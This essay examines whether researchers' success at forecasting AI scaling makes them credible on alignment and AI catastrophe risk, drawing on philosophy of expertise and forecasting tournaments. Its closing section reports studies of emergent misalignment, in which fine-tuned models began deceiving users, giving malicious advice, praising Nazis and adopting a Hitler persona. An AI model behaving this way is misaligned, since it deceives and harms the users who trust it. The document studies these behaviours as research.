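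Even a record in the right subject can mislead if too many people rely on it. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, all of whom could see how accurate the others' past predictions had been. In one version the scientists only ranked each other, and in the other they also moved their own opinions toward those of the top-ranked members. Deferring in this way made the community less accurate overall and made prestige a worse guide to who was right, because everyone settled too early on the views of a few. Real research is much more complex than estimating a coin's bias, but if alignment researchers deferred to colleagues who had been right about scaling, their agreement would look like independent support when much of it was repetition.

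### What the record adds

One can reasonably argue that success in one subject is some evidence of credibility in another. In *The General Factor Of Correctness* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether people who are right about one disputed question tend to be right about others. He half-seriously suggests taking investment advice from economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture when that was still a fringe view. If there is a general skill of weighing evidence, those economists have shown some of it. Alexander would score people only where they disagree with the expert consensus, since anyone can be right by repeating what experts think. The early believers in scaling do well by this standard because many of their colleagues doubted them.

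Alexander also says the general skill might just be intelligence, education, or the ability to attach sensible probabilities to one's beliefs. A more serious problem for this report is his suggestion that the correlation might come almost entirely from people who reason badly. People who believe in Bigfoot and astrology may be wrong about many other things, even if there is no general difference among people who reason well. Amodei and Lifland are both well-informed and careful, so a correlation of that kind wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

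A good record can also come from luck. A reader's comment on Slate Star Codex describes a swindler who telephones 1,000 people, telling half that a stock will rise and half that it will fall. He then calls back only those who received the correct prediction and divides them again. After eight rounds, about four people remain, all convinced that he is never wrong. Nobody set out to deceive the public about scaling, but AI researchers have bet their careers on many different ideas, and we hear from the ones whose ideas worked. When several of them made the same bet for the same reasons, their successes also aren't independent.

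This objection is stronger against the bet on usefulness than against the scaling formula, because luck can't plausibly explain the forecast of GPT-4's loss. But other competent teams can use the method behind that forecast, and some have, so its success is the weakest evidence of anyone's general judgment.

If a listener knew only that one of two speakers had been right about scaling, they could reasonably trust that speaker a little more about AI behavior and safety. How much more is partly an empirical question, which forecasting tournaments can help answer. But listeners can usually also look at each speaker's work on those subjects, which is much more direct evidence.

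### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, is much less willing to treat a record in one subject as evidence in another. He uses the term for experts who judge questions in fields where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the treatments and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud.

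Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough relevant evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret it. Someone who trespasses on another field may lack either or both. A brilliant statistician who has never seen alignment test results lacks evidence. A pretraining researcher at an AI company may have seen plenty of results and still lack the skill to tell whether a model behaved well because it is well-meaning or because it recognized the test.

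Trespassing is especially easy on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. His examples include what killed the dinosaurs, which involves geology, paleontology, climatology and oceanography, and whether people have free will. Experts in one of the fields can recognize that their expertise is relevant and forget that the question also requires expertise they lack.

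One of the three defenses Ballantyne considers for a trespasser is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as most scientists would say of astrology. This is sometimes true, but people are quick to think it of fields they don't know. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter. That is rarely true while a dispute continues, and the scaling formula can't settle questions about AI behavior because it has no term for behavior.

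Trespassers may be most tempted to defend themselves by saying that their skills transfer. Ballantyne draws on psychology and finds that skills do transfer between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at a target under water. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Skills transfer much less dependably between less similar tasks. Brazilian children who could do arithmetic while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school.

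People also apply a skill to problems it can't solve. Researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 said the problem was easy because he only had to add. Extending a line on a graph has worked extremely well for scaling researchers, and it is similarly tempting to apply that method to questions the graph doesn't cover.

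Ballantyne concludes that a good record in one field doesn't show that the skill has transferred to another. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz without having studied it, we should ask to hear the pianist play jazz. He allows an exception when the expert has reason to think the two subjects have the same underlying structure, as the boys did when they knew the next target would also be under water.

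A record in one subject can be some evidence of ability in a related one. Most people would bet on a classical pianist to play jazz better than someone who had never touched a piano. But the classical record is a poor reason to prefer that pianist to a jazz pianist. A scaling researcher who disagrees with someone who has spent years on alignment is closer to the second comparison.

### Is anyone an expert on alignment?

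Ballantyne doesn't discuss AI, but how hard it is to align AI is the kind of question he calls hybridized. Answering it requires knowing how training shapes a model's behavior, how to interpret the model's internal computations, and how to design tests for a model that may detect that it is being tested. Whether AI will be safe is a broader question, because it also depends on what companies and governments do. Expertise in scaling covers one part of this, how capable models are likely to become.

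Ballantyne suggests that experts who haven't mastered every field a question involves can still answer honestly in two ways. They can answer only the part in their own field, or they can make a conditional claim and leave others to judge whether the condition holds. For example, a scaling researcher could say that if methods of checking models improve no faster than they have so far, models will soon become too capable for those methods to check. Pachocki's warning about scaling at full speed has roughly this form.

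It's less clear that alignment has experts whose field others could trespass on. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, which it exists to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows the secondary questions thoroughly is an expert in a weak sense, even if their answers to the primary ones are wrong. Alignment has many experts in this weak sense, who are familiar with the experiments, the arguments and the known ways for a test to fail. But nobody has a record on the primary question of how hard it will be to align systems far more capable than today's, because nobody has built such systems.

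This partly supports the defense that the other field has nothing to contribute, which Amodei comes close to making with his remark about people who don't build AI systems. If he is right and the theoretical arguments for pessimism are worth very little, an outsider would lose little by ignoring them, but would be no more reliable as a result. When a field has no proven experts, it is sensible to be less confident in everyone's answers, including those of people with excellent records elsewhere.

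### Who draws the boundaries?

Accusing someone of epistemic trespassing assumes that the field belongs to someone else. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who decides that. He says that experts are, in practice, mostly people whom other experts accept, and that a group can accept its own members for decades without knowing what it claims to know. He calls this epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists who kept promising that their theory would be testable and a school of macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to the economy.

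Smith thinks squatting is easier where there is no objective test. Chemists can make useful things happen and tell others how to repeat them, which cranks can't do. Loss forecasting passes this test easily. Alignment research passes it in places, for instance when a new way of training stops a particular kind of bad behavior, but not yet in predicting the behavior of much more capable models. Alignment researchers therefore have to answer a scaling researcher's argument and can't dismiss the researcher just for coming from outside their circle.

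Smith also argues that outsiders can be useful. The journalist Zeynep Tufekci was right about masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic when public health agencies were wrong. In a study he quotes, business researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters why people in each other's fields avoid uncomfortable safety gear and how to change that. Each group thought of more novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. That is a good reason to listen to outsiders' ideas, but a novel idea may not be reliable. Someone can check a new idea for safety gear by making the gear and seeing whether people wear it, whereas a listener who defers to a scaling researcher's conclusion about catastrophe accepts it without such a check.

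Other philosophers writing on trespassing reply that neighboring fields overlap, so crossing a boundary is justified more often than Ballantyne allows. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the hematologist in charge rejects it because the patient can't absorb the nutrition it requires. The hematologist has responsibly overruled a specialist on a cancer treatment, because the two fields share a good deal of medical knowledge and the objection draws on it. The hematologist would not have the same authority over the choice between two cancer drugs.

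This seems the most useful way to think about scaling researchers, because it lets us judge each of their claims separately. When Pachocki explains how better pretraining affects monitoring, he is discussing a topic where pretraining and alignment overlap. He would be outside that overlap if he used only his pretraining expertise to predict whether a well-meaning model will stay well-meaning through long training on hard objectives.

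### Saying so

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that experts speaking outside their fields should make clear that they are not giving expert testimony when listeners are likely to think they are. One of his examples is a meteorologist who goes on television to discuss global warming and gets a question about marine life.

Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, accepts that a disclaimer may be enough on television but doubts that it is enough in court. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat on a guard, and the state tried him for attempted murder. The charge required an act that could have killed, and saliva doesn't transmit HIV. But a psychologist and an orthopedic surgeon, both testifying as experts on HIV, told the jury that the guard could have caught it. The jury convicted Weeks, and three courts upheld the verdict. Satta argues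 that jurors may forget a disclaimer during hours of testimony, and that a court already tells them to defer when it admits a witness as an expert.

Public discussion of AI lies somewhere between these settings. No judge decides who may speak, but an introduction as chief scientist or chief executive does some of the same work, and it stays in the audience's minds longer than a qualification halfway through. The researchers in the previous section often admit to being uncertain, but this is a different admission from the one Gerken wants. Experts can be uncertain within their own fields. His rule would have a speaker say something like "my work on scaling doesn't qualify me to judge this". (Amodei, with his own record in safety research, wouldn't need to say it about every safety question.)

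### Mixed skills in one job

Professionals can also be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call this "fractionated expertise" in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and believe it is the norm. Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, and neither can observers, because confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. These findings concern intuitive judgments, so they apply to a researcher's feeling that alignment will probably work out, or that it won't, but not to a loss forecast calculated from a formula.

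### Why listeners give too much credit

An impression of one quality can affect judgments of others, which psychologists call the halo effect. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed each student one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students didn't realize that their general impression of him had affected these ratings.

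*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) looked for a similar effect on judgments of competence. Participants did a meaningless task, deciding whether colored shapes were "blaps". They also answered political questions, and after each answer they saw the response of one of four supposed fellow participants, which were really computer programs. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political questions and two on 20 percent. In each pair, one program was right about 80 percent of the shapes and the other about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Participants saw whether each answer about a shape was correct, so they could learn which of the four were good at the task.

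Participants then chose whose advice to see on new shapes, having been told that accuracy could earn them a bonus. The results below cover the 97 people in the first experiment and the 101 in the second who correctly identified which sources were similar to them. Skill ratings are out of 100.

| Source of advice | Times chosen, first experiment | Rated skill, first experiment | Times chosen, second experiment | Rated skill, second experiment |
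|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 33% | 75 | 33% | 72 |
| Like-minded and guessing | 30% | 69 | 27% | 67 |
| Opposed and accurate | 24% | 63 | 23% | 62 |
| Opposed and guessing | 13% | 56 | 18% | 58 |

In both experiments, participants rated a guesser who agreed with them about politics as more skilled than an accurate source who disagreed. They also chose the guesser's advice more often in the first experiment. In the second, the difference in choices was smaller and could have been due to chance.

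These experiments only partly resemble the scaling case. Marks and colleagues found that political agreement influenced judgments of skill, whereas a listener impressed by scaling laws infers skill in one subject from skill in another. They also tested whether accuracy about shapes made a source seem more similar to the participant, and found no overall effect. So neither experiment shows that people overrate a successful forecaster on other subjects. But participants made their mistake even after repeatedly seeing who was right about the shapes, and people hearing claims about future AI systems get no such feedback to correct them.

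The political result may itself be relevant, because people often come to the AI debate with a side. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* found that participants in its experiments did consider experts' training and experience. But when they knew an expert's views on abortion, agreeing with those views affected their judgment more than twice as much as the expert's having a relevant academic background. If the same is true of AI, people will be most impressed by the scaling record of researchers who share their optimism or pessimism.

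### Three conditions

This work suggests that a person's record in one subject deserves substantial weight in another when both require the same skill, the person has the evidence needed to answer the new question, and mistakes get corrected about equally well in both.

Shared skill means that answering the new question takes the same skill that the earlier success demonstrated. Forecasting loss takes skill in designing comparable measurements, fitting a curve to them and judging how far to extend it. That skill would also help someone forecast how often larger models will give a forbidden answer on a fixed test, as long as the test keeps measuring the same thing. It would be little help in deciding whether a model that refuses does so because it has something like good character.

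Ballantyne points out, in discussing the transfer defense, that skill is not enough without evidence. Loss curves contain almost no evidence about how a model is disposed to behave. A researcher inside an AI company may have seen much other evidence, including unpublished tests. That evidence is then the reason to listen to the researcher, and a colleague who had the same access but did not work on the scaling laws deserves the same hearing.

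People acquire skill through feedback, and the rest of us use feedback to find out whether they have it. *Too humble for words* describes the subjects that favor expertise as ones where events quickly and clearly refute wrong predictions and researchers can isolate causes. Pretraining fits this description well, because every run ends with a number and a team can do many small runs before a large one. Feedback on the everyday conduct of current models is slower and messier, but users complain and developers can make changes. People who forecast catastrophe have no comparable series of trials to learn from.

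Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. Each apparent success made him more confident. Test results could similarly mislead a developer whose models have learned to recognize tests, because each good result would increase the developer's confidence in the models even though the results no longer justify it.

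A claim about the next model's loss meets all three conditions. Pachocki's claim about monitoring partly meets them, since it draws on knowledge of pretraining and other laboratories can test it. The claims that alignment is tractable and that AI will probably destroy humanity meet none of them, so a listener needs a reason other than a scaling record to believe either one.

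## Do people who forecast one kind of question well forecast others well?

Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on whether accuracy carries over from one subject to another. Organizers ask many people for the probabilities of future events and score everyone's answers by the same rule. They can then check whether people who did well on one set of questions also do well on the next.

Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives an 80 percent chance that a government will fall by June, the score is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ if it falls and $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$ if it survives. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 on every question by always answering 50 percent.

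Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives scores on 157 questions for ten forecasters with good records whom the forecasting site Metaculus had hired. The median score was an excellent 0.0225, but a minority of bad misses raised the mean to 0.157.

### A general skill

The best evidence that forecasting skill is partly general comes from a four-year tournament on geopolitical and economic questions, which IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers online, picked out the 2 percent who consistently did best, and put them in teams of "superforecasters", which won easily.

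Superforecasters were substantially more accurate than regular forecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters after researchers pooled each group's predictions. The superforecasters' score is about a quarter lower. This ratio is more informative than the scores themselves because some researchers use a version of the Brier score that is twice as large. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70 percent of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, whereas only about 2 percent would have stayed if luck had put them there.

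*Asking Better Questions* attributes the forecasters' success mainly to how they thought rather than how much they knew about the subject. They treated beliefs as hypotheses to test, thought in numbers, and changed their minds when the facts changed. Habits like these could plausibly help with almost any question, including questions about AI.

The tournament evidence has limits. Superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, but the comparison was uneven because the organizers used a purpose-built algorithm to combine the superforecasters' answers and took the analysts' answers from a prediction market. The questions covered many countries and topics but were mostly of one type, with a clear outcome that arrived fairly soon. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns, in its review of earlier research, that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others.

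The superforecasters' record is also very different from a scaling researcher's. Superforecasters had to be right repeatedly about elections, wars and exchange rates, and no single method worked for all of these subjects. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss concerned one quantity and used one method. To find out whether the researchers who made it also have general forecasting skill, we would have to score them on a wide range of other questions.

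### Experts inside and outside their fields

Tetlock's earlier work was less favorable to experts. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) writes that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He wondered what "expert" could mean if they disagreed so much, and began collecting their predictions.

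Over about two decades, Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Some forecasts were about their own specialties and some were about other people's. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Within their own fields, specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields.

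Political experts were almost as accurate outside their specialties as within them, but their accuracy was low in both. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts in either case. A political expert's success in one area was therefore a poor reason to expect success in another.

Tetlock also found that how experts thought mattered more than what they knew. He borrowed a distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties. Researchers who trusted in scale early and with conviction were relying on one big idea, and they deserve credit for being right. But they may well be tempted to use that idea again, including for long-range forecasts about AI, their own specialty.

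These were political forecasts, where feedback is slow and disputed, so they are closer to forecasts about alignment than to forecasts about loss.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons and related subjects to forecast threats to humanity. From June through October they answered questions about events from 2024 to 2100.

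The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. Hadshar and the institute give the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Here, a catastrophe means AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
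| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their arguments, and could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Yet after four months, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

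They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially when their forecasts would not be tested soon. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not unusual. This makes it harder to settle the argument with track records, because people who disagree about 2100 may not disagree enough about 2024 for the results to show whose forecasts are better.

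The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a more intensive exchange between AI-risk skeptics and people who were concerned. The exchange narrowed a gap of roughly twenty percentage points between their forecasts by about one point. The two sides were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity at some point in the next thousand years. The skeptics put the probability at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent, so a good part of the original disagreement may have been about when and how things go wrong.

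### How the near-term forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI progress: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), and the year AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

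| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and subject experts both underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off despite their proven general skill at forecasting. One might have expected the opposite result from the IARPA tournament.

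Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Most of the questions were about other subjects, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters can't correct their mistakes by always expecting technology to move faster.

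Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This supports the scaling researchers' method, at least for slow-changing quantities that people already measure. But many of the questions suited the algorithm because they were about such quantities, and no one has a trend line for catastrophes caused by AI.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk over the rest of the century. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

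This is the closest direct test of whether being right about near-term questions makes someone credible about catastrophe, and its results gave no reason to favor either side. But with only 169 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 wouldn't have reached statistical significance even if everyone had answered every question. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy, which makes any real correlation look weaker than it is. The accuracy scores combined all subjects, so they could hide a link between long-run risk estimates and accuracy on AI alone. The results also don't show which side is right about 2100.

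The experts' better forecasts about AI don't necessarily support their greater worry about it, because the experts and superforecasters differed in many other ways. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report's finding that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Its members may have followed AI closely, which would help them forecast benchmarks, and may also have been worried about AI before forecasting. Another commenter notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been an unusual group.

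The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. The wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody showed how much less.

### Choosing the record that suits the conclusion

Before any of the questions had resolved, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favored the superforecasters' lower estimates of biological catastrophe, partly because of their track record. It cited limited evidence that superforecasters had done better than experts in other areas. In one case, they had outperformed academics at estimating the range in which the effects of development programs would fall. The essay acknowledged that this is very different from forecasting biological catastrophe over a century.

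Its other main support is intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well people predict each other's forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the tournament also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this well gave lower estimates of catastrophe. The effect looks large among AI experts, where the fifth who were best at it put extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent instead of 3 percent, but that fifth was five people. The superforecasters' advantage at this task also came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts with each other. It is hard to see why skill at predicting the opinions of people you know would help you predict how an advanced AI system will behave.

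*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) tried a similar comparison in a survey about whether computers might come to have minds. It measured accuracy by how well participants predicted the answers of others in their own field on two questions. Of about 50 correlations between that accuracy and participants' other answers, only four were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The only consistent pattern was that participants who predicted better expected faster growth once digital minds exist. They did not have systematically different views about whether such minds are possible.

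Someone who wants a higher estimate of AI risk can also find forecasters with strong records who gave one. Another participant in the discussion of the tournament pointed out that several forecasters with outstanding recent results, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The participant acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that community ties could explain the difference. If good general forecasting records identified who was right about catastrophe, the estimates of forecasters with such records shouldn't differ so much.

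### Newer forecasts of AI progress

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It gives a better view of how people revise their forecasts as AI improves. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier. They rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

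In the same survey, panelists forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, about double the April figure and already close to both groups' forecasts for the end of the year.

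Other scored forecasts show the same tendency. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon. Todd thinks that anyone who took what the leaders expected within six months and allowed six to eighteen months for it would have done pretty well.

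This is good evidence for listening to people inside AI companies about the speed of progress. Todd also scored his own forecasts and admits they were too low. The superforecasters' trouble is striking because their skill is well established. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

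Alexander also describes AI forecasters whose skill did not transfer. AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse when the institute tested them on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. These questions covered familiar subjects and differed only in form.

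### From speed to risk

Knowing how fast AI will progress helps somewhat in forecasting catastrophe, because a weak system can't do as much damage as a strong one. To get a rough estimate of how much it helps, we can use a survey the institute ran after the tournament, which had participants suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the median expert's from 2 to 6 percent.

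Before they made that assumption, the experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters'. Afterward it was still six times as high. These ratios are approximate because the wording of the two questions differed slightly and only 21 to 23 experts answered. Disagreement about how soon powerful AI would arrive explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it must come from different views of what would happen after it arrived, including how the systems would behave and whether people could stop them.

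In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress through 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. A scaling researcher who has predicted the pace of progress well can offer valuable evidence about whether progress will be slow or rapid, but that record doesn't show whether 10 percent is the right estimate if progress is rapid.

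People with similar records on forecasting the speed of AI progress also disagree about other questions, such as alignment. Eli Lifland, who doubts Amodei's optimism about alignment, helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. Their forecasts were somewhat too fast, as the company leaders' were. This record is respectable, but it doesn't settle Lifland's disagreement with Amodei about alignment.

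Waiting for the long-run questions to resolve will be of limited help. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2100, the experts' forecast of 12 percent would earn a Brier score of 0.0144 and the superforecasters' 2.13 percent a score of about 0.0005. The superforecasters would score better, but the small margin would prove little, because a catastrophe would probably not have happened even if the risk had been 12 percent. A catastrophe would separate the two groups more clearly, but too late for the result to be of much use. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and should at least show whether people who were accurate over two years are still accurate over eight.

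Almost none of the scored questions concern what models are disposed to do. They cover benchmark results, the length of tasks and the cost of hydrogen, and the panel's other surveys cover topics such as company valuations, robotics and life expectancy. These are easier to score than dispositions. But even a well-defined question can fail to capture what it was meant to measure. The panel had asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released. Deception or obedience would be much harder to define in advance than a release restriction.

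A direct test would score the same people's forecasts of a model's loss and of its behavior, then compare the scores. None of these studies did that, although surveys asking researchers to predict the result of a behavioral experiment come closer.

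## How well have researchers predicted how models would behave?

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues published an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for computer code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to deceive people, give malicious advice and praise the Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

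In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says he knows of no theory or argument that predicted the result. His team also ran what he calls "a little survey", describing the experiment and asking people to guess the outcome without revealing that it was surprising. The respondents didn't expect the result. Evans is recalling an informal survey, so his account can't show how large the surprise was, or whether people with good records on scaling guessed better than the rest.

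Some people had long expected training to generalize in strange ways, and they deserve some credit for anticipating this kind of result. But their prediction would have fit any other odd behavior equally well, and it doesn't help developers tell which training data is dangerous.

### Explaining the surprise afterward

Evans's team repeated the training with the flaws removed from the code, and the misalignment went away. It also mostly went away when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for instance to prepare a class on computer security. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment, and it mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone who trusted it.

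Evans's explanation is that the assistant is a character the model plays, assembled from the many characters in its pretraining text. Training on the insecure code pushes the model toward a generally malicious character because such characters are common in that text, while one who is honest and kind about everything except Python code is very unusual. Amodei's account of personas is similar. Evans says that nobody has a full explanation.

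The idea that training selects characters has led to at least one successful prediction, which is that training a model on harmless facts about a bad character should be enough to make it adopt that character. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on about 90 innocuous answers they had written to match Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and described his political aims, which the team had deliberately left out of the training examples. Evans admits that the team "played around with things a bit" to make it work, so the experiment showed that a model could behave this way but didn't forecast that it would.

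They found another case by accident when fine-tuning on about 200 examples of obsolete bird names produced a model that acted as though it were living in the 19th century. It cited the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed the period's views about women. The same data has this effect on only some models, and the team is still trying to understand why.

AI companies build internal models that answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. According to Evans, Anthropic also accidentally gave some of its models of this kind malicious tendencies, beyond a willingness to help malicious users. People were already using these models while developing new ones.

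Could someone have seen emergent misalignment coming by experimenting on small models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss? Probably not with this data. Weaker models showed much less of the effect after training on insecure code, perhaps because they didn't understand what was wrong with it. In a talk from April 2025, Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*, reported that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. A forecaster who had started with the weak models would have seen a minor curiosity. (Researchers later found other training data that affects weaker models too, but they found it because they already knew what to look for.)

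It's also hard to say how large the effect is. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, describes fine-tuning models on two harmless but strange datasets. One expressed unusual aesthetic preferences and the other a liking for toilet humor. After training on the first, 5.9 percent of the models' coherent answers met a common definition of emergent misalignment, and after the second, 4.5 percent did. Another study had found 4.0 percent after training on deliberately bad code. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but it suggests that almost any odd training may cause a few misaligned answers, and that a low rate isn't good evidence that a model has become malicious.

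Evans reads the aesthetic results differently, arguing that a character who wants to be unhelpful might well recommend terrible films if films are all anyone asks about. That may be true, but if the character theory can explain misalignment after training on malicious code, wrong math answers and bad taste in movies, it is hard to name training data that would be safe under the theory.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single misalignment rate also depends on which model does the judging, what threshold the judge uses and which questions the researchers ask. When researchers measured eight kinds of behavior separately, models with similar overall rates often behaved very differently, and some with low overall rates had changed substantially in one respect. Scaling researchers had a large advantage because they were predicting loss, a single number that means the same thing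 for a small model and a large one. Much of the difficulty in forecasting behavior comes from not having such a number.

### Trends that changed direction

Researchers had already tried to predict how larger models would behave from trends in smaller ones. The results come from models that are long out of date but are still the main evidence on whether such trends continue.

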